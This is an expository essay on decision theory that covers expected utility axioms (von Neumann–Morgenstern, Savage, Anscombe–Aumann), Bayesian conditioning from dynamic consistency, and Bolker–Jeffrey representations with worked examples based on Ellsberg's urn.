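# Generalised representations of preferences and beliefs that recover expected utility and Bayesian conditioning

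## Expected utility, conditioning and what it means to recover them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its standard account, expected utility theory, describes the agent with two functions. A probability function records how strongly the agent believes each proposition, and a utility function records how much it values each outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. When it learns something, it revises its probabilities by a fixed formula, called conditioning, and keeps its utilities the same. The usual foundation for this account is a group of theorems from the 1940s to the 1960s, which show that any agent whose preferences obey certain rules behaves as though it had two such functions.

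Some of the rules are demanding. The agent must be able to compare every pair of options, treat nothing as infinitely more important than something else, and never hold contradictory opinions. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have since built more general frameworks that relax some of these requirements. They usually check that restoring the requirements recovers expected utility and conditioning exactly. Frameworks differ in what they count as recovery, so we first need to state the classical theory precisely.

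### States, acts and an urn

In an example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random.

A state is a complete description of how the uncertain matter turns out, and exactly one state is true. Here the states are red, black and yellow. An event is a set of states, so "not yellow" is the event containing red and black. An outcome is whatever the agent ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If we order the states as red, black, yellow, a bet that pays one unit if the ball is red is the act (1, 0, 0). An act whose entries measure gains and losses in utility is called a gamble.

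The agent's preferences rank acts. The agent is indifferent between acts f and g if it finds each at least as good as the other. It strictly prefers f to g if it finds f at least as good as g but not the reverse.

A probability function P gives every event a number between 0 and 1. It gives the set of all states the number 1, and for two events that cannot both happen, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. A utility function u gives every outcome a real number. The expected utility of an act f is then

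EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summing over all states s.

An agent maximises expected utility if it finds f at least as good as g exactly when EU(f) is at least EU(g).

The contents of the urn fix P(red) at 1/3. They leave P(black) anywhere between 0 and 2/3. An agent that sees no reason to favour black over yellow may settle on 1/3 for each colour, and then a bet on red and a bet on black both have expected utility 1/3, while a bet on "black or yellow" has 2/3. (Many people choose in this urn as no single probability function allows, which is why Ellsberg proposed it.)

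### What the classical theorems assume and deliver

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In their setting, an agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over a fixed set of prizes. A University of Pittsburgh lecture, *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), states their theorem for a finite set of prizes: the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies the independence and Archimedean axioms if and only if there is a function v on prizes such that the agent ranks lotteries by the sum, over all prizes x, of v(x) times the probability of x.

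Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. The Archimedean condition means that if the agent strictly prefers lottery A to B and B to C, then a mixture of A and C is better than B when the share of C is small enough, and worse than B when the share of A is small enough. This prevents any prize from being infinitely better than another. The function v is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. If the best prize has value 1 and the worst has value 0, the value of any other prize is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that prize and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof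 of the theorem.

The agent is not given a probability for black in the urn, so the theorem does not apply. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this case in 1954 by deriving probability and utility together from preferences among acts. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out his postulates in modern form. The postulates use the term "null event" for an event on which what an act yields never affects the agent's preferences. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the null events are exactly those with probability zero.

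| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive. |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts agree on an event, their ranking does not depend on what they both yield there. |
| P3 | On a non-null event, replacing one outcome by another makes an act at least as good exactly when the new outcome is at least as good as the old. |
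| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent among all outcomes. |
| P6 | If f is strictly better than g, then for any outcome the states divide into finitely many events so small that writing this outcome into f or into g on any one of them leaves f strictly better. |
| P7 | If f is at least as good as each outcome g could yield, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with the ranking reversed, and given any event. |

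P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many outcomes. P7 extends the result to all acts and, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out, makes P3 redundant. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) states that, given all seven, exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, along with a bounded utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The probability function is additive over finitely many disjoint events, but Savage did not require it to be additive over infinite sequences of them.

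P6 differs from the other postulates in requiring events of arbitrarily small probability, and the urn has only three states. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/3 to each colour and prefers a sure outcome of utility 1 to a sure outcome of utility 0.9. The finest possible division of the states is into the three single colours, and putting an outcome of utility 0 into the better act on just one colour lowers its expected utility to 2/3, which is less than 0.9. So P6 fails even though the agent maximises expected utility. One solution is to add states, for instance by attaching an infinite sequence of coin tosses to each draw. Abdellaoui and Wakker instead weaken the postulate to an Archimedean condition (there is no infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely, non-null events) and a solvability condition (if improving an act across some event would lift it from worse than a rival to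 better, improving it on part of that event must produce indifference). Finite state spaces with equally likely states and two prizes satisfy both conditions, which covers simple bets on the urn with probability 1/3 for each colour.

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way by keeping the state space finite and letting each act assign a lottery to each state. The usual example is a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. People may disagree about each horse's chance of winning, but they agree on the wheel's chances, which can therefore be used to measure an agent's probabilities for the race. If the agent is indifferent between receiving a prize if a particular horse wins and a lottery that pays the same prize with chance q, then q is the agent's probability that the horse will win.

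The axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to these richer acts, plus state independence, which requires the agent to rank roulette lotteries the same way in every non-null state. If the agent strictly prefers some act to another, the axioms yield a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and a unique probability function. *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* notes that without state independence, the other axioms still yield an additive formula, but it has a separate utility function for each state and does not determine unique probabilities.

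Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, extends this criticism to Savage. Savage's unique probability depends on the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and no pattern of choice among acts could refute that convention. If we multiply each state's probability by any positive, bounded function γ of the states, rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by γ, the ranking of acts stays the same. In the urn example, if γ is 2 for red and 1 for the other colours, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and every outcome is worth half as much when the ball is red. A bet on red and a bet on black still have the same expected utility, 1/4. An agent's probability function is therefore unique only given the convention, and the same caution applies to any framework that recovers it.

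Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object to Savage's related assumption that every outcome has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. In their example, the agent has to evaluate arriving in a nearby city by plane in a state where the airline has cancelled the flight. They show that for acts with finitely many outcomes, two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent is not indifferent between the two.

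### Conditioning from dynamic consistency

On learning that an event E has occurred, an agent that conditions replaces P(A), for every event A, by

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Conditioning on E gives states outside E probability zero and preserves the relative probabilities of states inside E. If each colour in the urn has probability 1/3, then P(not yellow) is 2/3, and learning "not yellow" raises the probabilities of red and black from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 each.

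None of the theorems above supports this formula, because each concerns a single ranking at a single time. An agent could maximise expected utility with P before learning E and with an unrelated function Q afterwards. Dynamic consistency connects the two rankings. It requires the agent to choose, after learning E, what it would have planned beforehand to choose in that case. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

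The exact condition is that, for any two acts f and g with the same outcomes outside E, the agent finds f at least as good as g before learning E if and only if it finds f at least as good as g afterwards. An agent with a fixed budget may sensibly spread its bets over all three colours and then, on hearing "not yellow", wish it had put nothing on yellow, without being inconsistent. Hanany and Klibanoff use a case of this sort to explain why the condition should compare only acts with the same outcomes outside E. The derivation also assumes that, after the agent learns E, what an act would have yielded outside E no longer counts. Economists call this premise consequentialism.

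Now let the agent maximise expected utility both times, with the same utility function u, using P before and Q after. Take acts f and g that agree outside E. In the comparison beforehand, the terms for states outside E are identical on both sides and cancel. The agent finds f at least as good exactly when

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s)), summing over the states in E.

Afterwards, the preference between the two acts must follow the same inequality with P replaced by Q, which gives E probability 1. Dynamic consistency requires the two inequalities to agree for every such pair of acts.

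Suppose s and t are two states in E, both with positive probability, and an act is changed so that its utility rises by a in s and falls by b in t. Before learning E, the agent is indifferent to the change exactly when P(s) × a = P(t) × b. It must be indifferent to the same change afterwards, so Q(s) × a = Q(t) × b, and hence Q(s)/Q(t) = P(s)/P(t). (A state in E that had probability zero made no difference before, so it can make none after.) The later probabilities are therefore the earlier ones on E multiplied by a constant. Since they must sum to 1, the constant is 1/P(E), which gives the ratio formula. The argument needs a set of outcomes rich enough for such a and b to exist, which lotteries provide.

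Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gave the first explicit proof in a setting with no objective probabilities. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, proved a version for an agent that receives a signal. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) uses the result to separate statistical posteriors that express beliefs from those that do not.

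Suppose the agent violates conditioning by starting with probability 1/3 for each colour but moving to 0.6 for red and 0.4 for black on hearing "not yellow". It can choose a gamble that pays 1 on red or one that pays 1.2 on black, and both pay nothing on yellow. Before the news, the gamble on black is better, with an expected payoff of 0.4 against 1/3. After the news, the gamble on red looks better, at 0.6 against 0.48, and the agent switches. Judging by its initial probabilities, it would have paid up to about 0.067 not to hear whether the ball was yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff make the general point that without dynamic consistency, free information can have negative value.

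Some economists would rather give up the premise, at least as a description of people. *Conservative Updating* (2021) keeps expected utility at every stage but lets the agent hold on to its old beliefs. The agent is then sure to keep to a planned choice after the news only if it prefers that choice whether or not the event occurs. Expected utility before and after the news therefore does not by itself imply conditioning.

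It also matters which event the agent has learned, because "the ball is not yellow" and "someone told me the ball is not yellow" are different events. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that the announcer is truthful, and otherwise expects to hear "not yellow" whatever the colour. The announcement has probability 1 if the ball is red or black and 0.1 if it is yellow, so conditioning on hearing it gives red a probability of 1/2.1, or about 0.476, instead of 1/2. An observer who took the announcement at face value would think the agent had updated wrongly. Noor and Yang prove that a class of seemingly non-Bayesian agents conditions in this way, on a mixture of the stated source and a suspected alternative.

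Two limits remain. If P(E) is zero, the ratio formula divides by zero, and dynamic consistency does not restrict what the agent believes next. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls this a major drawback of the standard model. The second limit concerns Karni's rival pairs. Conditioning still works when one pair replaces the other, provided the agent cannot influence the states. For example, the urn agent with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 moves to 2/3 and 1/3 on hearing "not yellow" and, with utilities on red still halved, stays indifferent between red and black. Karni cites insurance, where the client's care affects the risk, as a case in which ascribing the wrong pair can lead to wrong predictions about the client's preferences after new information.

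### Incomplete and inconsistent attitudes

Two quite different things can keep an agent outside the classical theory.

Preferences are incomplete when they leave some pair of options unranked. An agent facing the urn might decline to form any view about black and yellow, and prefer one gamble to another only if the first does better on average under every possible mix of the 60 balls. This agent does not rank a bet on red against a bet on black, since black has the better chance if all 60 balls are black and no chance if none are. A small bonus shows how this differs from indifference. If 0.01 is added to every payoff of the bet on red, an indifferent agent would strictly prefer that bet, but this agent would still have no preference. Its attitudes are not contradictory. The function that gives each colour 1/3 fits every preference it has, and so do many others.

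Attitudes are inconsistent when no single pair of probability and utility functions can satisfy them all. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/3 to drawing a red ball, 1/3 to black and 1/2 to yellow, the only possible colours. It has an exact opinion about every colour, but the probabilities sum to 7/6. If it pays those prices for three bets, each returning 1 if its colour is drawn, it spends 7/6, gets back exactly 1 and loses 1/6 for certain. Adding opinions won't remove the inconsistency. The agent has to withdraw one, or it has to be described with a framework that can represent contradictory opinions without treating them as meaningless.

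An agent can suffer from both at once, silent about some options and contradictory about others.

### What counts as recovering the classical theory

Some frameworks recover expected utility by restricting the mathematical objects they use. A common generalisation replaces the single probability function with a set of priors and scores each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set has only one member, that score is the act's ordinary expected utility. We learn little about the agent from this, because the size of the set is a feature of the model and we still don't know which preferences correspond to a one-member set.

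Adding axioms answers that question. Without completeness, von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms allow an agent to leave lotteries unranked; restoring completeness brings back a single utility function. Without the Archimedean condition, an agent may care about safety first and about money only to break ties, which no real-valued utility function can express. With the condition restored, real numbers suffice. Sometimes the two routes coincide. Suppose an agent prefers one act to another only when the first has higher expected utility under every prior in its set. If two of its priors give an event A different probabilities, and c lies strictly between them, the agent cannot rank a bet that pays 1 on A against a sure c. So if its preferences are complete, the set contains only one prior.

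A framework may recover expected utility without specifying how an agent learns, so conditioning needs separate treatment. A general update rule recovers conditioning if it agrees with the ratio formula when applied to the restricted objects. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) studies the economist Truman Bewley's model, in which an agent requires unanimity among its priors, and reports that dynamic consistency is equivalent to conditioning each prior separately. With one prior, this is ordinary conditioning. Hanany and Klibanoff's update rules can depend on the agent's earlier plan and on which acts were available to it. They prove that Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent rule if preferences have the expected utility form before and after the update and the update does not depend on the set of available acts.

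Reducing to Bayesian conditioning when there is only one prior is a weak test of an update rule, because rules that pass it can disagree when there are several priors. One such rule conditions every prior on the observed event. Another, maximum likelihood updating, conditions only the priors that gave the event the highest probability, which can leave the agent with quite different beliefs. The choice between these rules therefore has to rest on something else.

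## Preferences over propositions: probability and value as two measures

Savage's agent has beliefs about states, cares about outcomes, and chooses between acts. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which all three are propositions, such as "The ball is red", "I win the prize" and "I bet on red". The agent believes each proposition to some degree, and each has a value, which measures how good it would be to learn that it is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker then found axioms for the theory. They recover expected utility from a less demanding set of comparisons than Savage's, but they don't fully separate belief from value, because two agents with different probabilities and different values can rank every proposition alike.

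### Jeffrey's equation

Suppose a proposition A can come true in n mutually exclusive ways, A1 to An. Its value is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(Ai) × P(Ai | A), summing over the ways Ai.

For two disjoint propositions A and B, this becomes

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose an agent gives each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of 1/3, and will gain 2 if the ball is red and lose 1 otherwise. Red then has value 2, and black and yellow each have value −1. Learning "not yellow" would be moderately good news, worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The tautology T, which is true whatever happens, has value (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. Jeffrey proposed giving the tautology a value of zero, so that good news has positive value and bad news has negative value.

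No term in the equation represents a final outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on beliefs about what will follow.

Let A be the proposition that the agent chooses the act f, and divide A according to the state s. Jeffrey's equation reduces to Savage's formula if choosing f gives no evidence about the state, so that P(s | A) = P(s), and the value of "A and s" depends only on the outcome, so that it equals u(f(s)). The equation then gives V(A) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), which is the expected utility of f.

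Savage needs both conditions throughout, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the problem this causes. If the agent likes lemonade better in hot weather, its outcomes have to mention the weather, or the second condition fails. But Savage's agent ranks every function from states to outcomes, so it must rank an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank this act, because the matching proposition is a contradiction. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours Jeffrey's framework largely because the agent can have beliefs about its own choices and need not rank anything it considers impossible.

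Broome uses a prisoner's dilemma between twins to show a problem with giving up the first condition. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Then acting nice has value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nasty has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet acting nasty gets you 2 more if your twin is nice and 1 more if she is nasty, and your choice has no influence on hers, so most people think a self-interested player should act nasty. Broome answers that V measures how good a proposition would be, so you would be justifiably pleased to learn that you were going to act nice, but what to choose is a separate question.

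Causal decision theorists can answer that question without changing the basic values. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* describes James Joyce's version, which replaces the probability of a world given A with the probability that the world would come about if A were true.

### Bolker's axioms and theorem

Bolker (1966) supplied the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*. His agent ranks all the members of a complete atomless Boolean algebra except the contradiction. A Boolean algebra contains the negation of each of its members and the disjunction of any two. "Complete" extends this to infinite disjunctions. "Atomless" means that every proposition except the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones, so no proposition in the algebra fully describes the world. The urn example fits this structure if the agent can always add further detail, such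 as the results of more coin tosses.

The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy three further axioms.

- Averaging: if A and B are disjoint and A is strictly better than B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- Continuity: take a sequence of ever weaker propositions whose disjunction is A, or of ever stronger ones whose conjunction is A. If A lies strictly between two other propositions in the ranking, so do all but finitely many members of the sequence.
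- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are pairwise disjoint, the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C, and it is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then it is also indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D disjoint from A and B.

Impartiality is easier to understand as a test of equal probability. Let A and B both have value 1, and let C have value 0 and probability 0.2. If A and B also have probability 0.2 each, "A or C" and "B or C" both have value 0.5. If B has only probability 0.1, the value of "B or C" drops to 1/3. So the agent is indifferent between the disjunctions exactly when A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the agent uses. Broome admits that this explanation relies on the expected utility theory that the axiom is supposed to support, and he finds the same problem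 with Savage's P4.

Bolker's existence theorem states that any ranking satisfying these axioms can be represented by a probability measure P and a second additive measure Q, which may take negative values. The agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) is at least Q(B)/P(B). If we define V(A) as Q(A)/P(A), Jeffrey's equation follows from the additivity of P and Q.

The averaging axiom implies that every proposition in the ranking has positive probability. If A were better than B and B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, which the axiom forbids. The ratio formula for conditioning therefore never divides by zero, but the agent has to leave out of the algebra anything it gives probability zero, such as an exact value for a continuously varying quantity.

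### Two measures and the maps between them

The second measure is the product Q(A) = P(A)V(A). In 2009 Vladimir Nesov noticed that preferences treat the two measures much alike, and that one can mix them without changing the ranking. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later turned this into a picture. Draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), Q(A)). The arrow for a disjoint union is the sum of the arrows for its parts, and the value of a proposition is the slope of its arrow. Averaging is then plain geometry, since the sum of two arrows points in a direction between them. (Sets of desirable gambles go further and put beliefs and values into a single cone.)

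If preference depends only on the order of the slopes, many pairs of measures will do. Consider the linear map

P'(A) = dP(A) + cQ(A) and Q'(A) = bP(A) + aQ(A).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the matching changes in probability and value:

P'(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d) and V'(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d).

A little algebra then yields

V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)].

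The map preserves every ranking if ad − bc is positive and cV(A) + d is positive for every A. The second condition keeps all the new probabilities positive. For the probability of T to stay at 1, cQ(T) + d must also equal 1. Bolker's uniqueness theorem adds the converse, that any two pairs representing the same ranking are related by such a map.

When c is 0, the map only moves the zero and changes the unit of value, which Savage's theory also allows. When c is not 0, the map changes probabilities too. With the tautology kept at zero and a equal to 1, the formulas reduce to P' = P(1 + cV) and V' = V/(1 + cV). For the urn agent with values 2, −1 and −1, setting c to 1/4 changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/2 for red and 1/4 for each other colour, and the values to 4/3, −4/3 and −4/3. "Not yellow" now has value 4/9 instead of 1/2, still below red and above the tautology. Asking the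 agent which proposition it would rather learn cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Since c can take any value between −1/2 and 1, the ranking is compatible with any probability for red strictly between 0 and 1.

The ranking determines the relative probabilities of propositions of equal value, so black and yellow stay equally likely. It also determines the probability of any proposition exactly as good as the tautology. But rival descriptions can differ on which of two propositions is more probable, as red and black show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that in Bolker's setting any two different probability functions must differ in this way on some pair.

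If values are unbounded both above and below, cV + d is positive everywhere only if c = 0. P is then unique, and V is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Savage's theory excludes such values because an agent could combine outcomes of ever greater utility into a gamble of infinite utility, as in the St Petersburg game. Jeffrey's agent can't form that gamble, because each proposition keeps the probability it already has. Broome points out, though, that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for their values to be unbounded in both directions.

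Two measures are enough only because of impartiality. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, studies the expression xP(A) − Q(A), which increases with the number x and equals zero when x is the value of A. Given continuity, averaging alone guarantees only that the value of A is the x at which some function, additive in A and increasing in x, equals zero. With a third positive measure R, for instance, the value of A could be the x that solves xP(A) + x³R(A) = Q(A). Such values satisfy averaging but generally violate Jeffrey's equation. Impartiality holds exactly when the measures obtained by varying x in such a function span a two-dimensional space. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, compares the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

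### Learning a proposition

When the agent learns E, it keeps only the part of each proposition that lies inside E. The arrow for A becomes (P(A and E), Q(A and E)), which has slope V(A and E). Dividing both coordinates by P(E) leaves the slope unchanged and turns the first coordinate into P(A and E)/P(E), which is ordinary conditioning.

This step commutes with the linear maps. Because P'(A and E) equals dP(A and E) + cQ(A and E), applying the map before or after the agent learns E gives the same two measures, up to a common scale factor. So the urn agent and its double, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, still rank everything alike after both learn "not yellow".

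The same fact shows that preferences alone do not force an agent to condition. Suppose dynamic consistency requires only that, after learning E, the agent ranks A above B exactly when it had ranked "A and E" above "B and E". The first urn agent could then change its probabilities from 1/3 for each colour to its double's new probabilities, 2/3 for red and 1/3 for black, as long as it also adopted its double's values. To rule this out, we must also assume that the agent's values for propositions inside E stay the same up to a choice of zero and unit. In an atomless algebra those values fill an interval (unless the agent is indifferent among all the propositions inside E), and no map with c different from 0 only shifts and stretches a whole interval, so c is 0 and the agent must condition. The derivation of conditioning for Savage-style acts made the corresponding assumption by using one utility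 function before and after the news.

This still leaves a choice of scale. Schwarz considers two equally likely worlds with basic values +1 and −1, and an agent that learns it is in the second. If the agent keeps its basic values, that world still has value −1. If it keeps the tautology at zero, the world now has value 0, because it is the only world still possible and so has the same value as the tautology. The first convention makes the value of A after learning E equal to V(A and E), and the second makes it V(A and E) − V(E). The two conventions can't be mixed, because the value of A after learning A would then be both V(A) and 0, which would give every proposition value 0.

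Each convention suits a different question. Suppose A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to the agent. If B is already true, the agent should pay $5 for A, which is V(A and B) − V(B). If we ask instead how happy the agent would be to learn A on the supposition that B is true, the $10 total seems the better answer. Schwarz recommends keeping basic values fixed but regards the disagreement as a matter of units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the two-measure picture, changing convention subtracts V(E) times the first coordinate from the second. This is a linear map with c = 0, and it changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities.

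### A rotation of thirty degrees

In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or right path and may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city, with value +1, and the right path to badlands full of bandits, with value −1. In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village, with value +0.5, and the left path to a swamp, with value −0.5. The traveller does not yet know which path it will take, so each of the four cases has probability 0.25.

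A counterclockwise rotation through 30 degrees replaces P with 0.866P − 0.5Q and Q with 0.5P + 0.866Q.

| Case | P | V | Q | Rotated P | Rotated Q | Rotated V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.342 | 3.73 |
| Right path, L-world | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.342 | −0.092 | −0.27 |
| Right path, R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.233 | 1.51 |
| Left path, R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.06 |
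| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.371 | 0.358 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.496 | 0.142 | 0.29 |

The left path is better before and after. The rotated probabilities sum to 0.866, and dividing both measures by that number restores a total of 1 without changing any value. The gap between the two paths grows from 2 to 4 in L-world and from 1 to about 1.45 in R-world. (Demski gives 0.9 for the second gap, which is a slip.)

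The beliefs look odd after the rotation. Each world still has probability 1/2, because each is exactly as good as the tautology. But the probability of L-world is now about 0.25 given the left path and 0.69 given the right. The traveller seems to think that going left is evidence of being in R-world, where going left is a mistake, and larger stakes in L-world compensate for this. The rotation must stay below 45 degrees in either direction. At 45 degrees counterclockwise the golden city would have probability zero, and beyond that its probability would be negative.

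### Can preferences separate belief from value?

Nesov concluded from the symmetry between the two measures that choosing prior probabilities is part of stating a preference, and that nobody can finish choosing them without also stating the preference. Some readers of Demski's account thought this gave too much weight to a mathematical trick. One objected that we can write any ranking as a ratio of two quantities and call the denominator "probability" without learning anything about belief.

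Preferences can rule out a probability function whatever values we pair it with. Suppose an agent ranks three disjoint propositions a, b and c in that order, but ranks "b or c" above "a or c". The three can't be equally likely, because "a or c" would then be better. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 with values 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the ranking, since they give "a or c" a value of 0.2 and "b or c" a value of 0.5. Once we fix the zero and unit of value, Bolker's theorem leaves only one number free, and that number can vary only within limits.

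Another reader found it strange that a rotation could make a traveller's path evidence about the world, and a third suggested treating the traveller's belief that the two are independent as a constraint. In this example, that constraint removes all the freedom in the probabilities. If the original probabilities are 1/4 each, a map multiplies them by 1 + c, 1 − c, 1 + 0.5c and 1 − 0.5c, in the order of the table. Path and world remain independent only if (1 + c)(1 + 0.5c) equals (1 − c)(1 − 0.5c), which requires c = 0. The constraint is a separate fact about the agent's beliefs and does not come from the ranking. A reader who follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes and derives probabilities from consistency conditions on belief, before considering preferences, would accept such facts from the start and see no puzzle.

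Savage fixes the split by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Demski considers it cheating to adopt axioms that rule out the rotation, and Karni's point that no choice among acts could refute Savage's convention lends this some support. Broome reports another explanation of the difference, from Bolker and Jeffrey, which is that Savage's agent supplies more data because it ranks acts that attach any outcome to any state. Some of those acts are causally impossible. Nobody can offer an agent fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, because coins do not control the weather. But an ordinary bet on the urn is possible, and we can reasonably treat the agent's attitude to it as evidence of its beliefs, so "cheating" is too strong. Belief and value are inseparable when a ranking of propositions is the only evidence and values are bounded on at least one side, but they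 can be separable if either condition fails.

Demski also favours Jeffrey's framework because it does not need a utility function defined on complete worlds. For example, suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from an infinite record of days, because no finite stretch without a press shows that a press will never come. The agent may still be able to compute the value of the propositions it considers. If it gives probability 1/4 to a first press on day one, 1/8 to day two and so on, with 1/2 for never, the value of its situation starts at 0, then falls to −3.33 after one day without a press and to −6 after two.

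Vanessa Kosoy doubts that the advantage is large. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite record of days is computable, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is not, so the value of the agent's situation is also uncomputable. Kosoy also objects that there may be no best policy when utilities are discontinuous in this way. Demski replies that one can instead require a bound on the agent's losses.

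Kosoy's broader objection concerns an agent whose picture of the physical world changes. She argues that letting the agent value high-level propositions directly is only a hint of a solution until someone specifies the language of those propositions and how observations change their values. She adds that her own theory, which uses sets of priors, handles the problem while keeping a utility function. Both objections apply to what Demski hoped to do with the framework and do not affect Bolker's theorem.

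### Adding conditional prospects

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats Savage and Jeffrey as describing different parts of one theory. He adds conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is off", to the ordinary propositions. We can then write a Savage act as a conjunction of conditionals, one for each state: if s1 then g1, and if s2 then g2, and so on. Its value is

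Σ V(si and gi) × P(si), summing over the states.

Jeffrey's equation still holds for ordinary propositions. It applies to disjunctions, while Savage's formula applies to conjunctions of conditionals, so the two do not conflict. Bradley's version of Savage's formula uses V(si and gi), which lets the value of gi depend on the state.

In this theory the agent's degree of belief in "if X then Y" is P(Y | X). The philosopher David Lewis and others proved that conditionals cannot generally satisfy this equation if they behave like ordinary propositions. Bradley keeps the equation and gives up the assumption that conditionals obey the full Boolean laws. (Another extension of Jeffrey's equation lets propositions be partly true.)

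Unlike Bolker, Bradley obtains a unique probability function, and without assuming state-independent utility. He instead assumes that there are neutral propositions, which make no difference to how good the relevant prospects are. The agent considers some of these exactly as likely as not, such as heads on a fair coin toss it does not care about. The agent can use them to compare differences in value, and a standard theorem of measurement theory then gives values that are unique up to the choice of unit once the tautology is assigned the value zero.

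In the urn example, this breaks the tie with a single comparison. Both agents consider the prospect "if heads, the ball is red, and if tails, it is black". For the agent with equal probabilities and values 2 and −1, the prospect is worth half of 2 minus half of 1, or 0.5, so this agent strictly prefers it to the tautology. For its double, with values 4/3 and −4/3, the prospect is worth 0, so the double is indifferent between it and the tautology.

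The comparison is also open to Jeffrey's complaint about Savage, since a coin cannot determine the colour of a ball. Bradley would reply that the agent is judging a possible feature of the world, not a gamble that someone has offered. He accepts that choices reveal such attitudes only indirectly. One of his technical axioms is stronger than the result needs. It requires that for any two prospects there be another whose value is the sum of theirs, and that for any prospect there be one with the opposite value. Values then have no upper or lower limit, which would be enough to make P unique in Bolker's theory as well. Bradley notes that a version restricted to prospects within certain bounds would also work, though the mathematics would be harder.

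### Gaps and contradictions

Bolker's axioms require complete preferences. Every pair of measures in his family gives the same complete ranking, whereas a set of priors can leave options unranked. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls his many probability functions a built-in form of imprecision, but they don't represent incomplete preferences. To model an agent with gaps in its preferences, we have to weaken the completeness axiom while still ranking propositions. Contradictory preferences are harder to accommodate. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three slopes can match its preferences.

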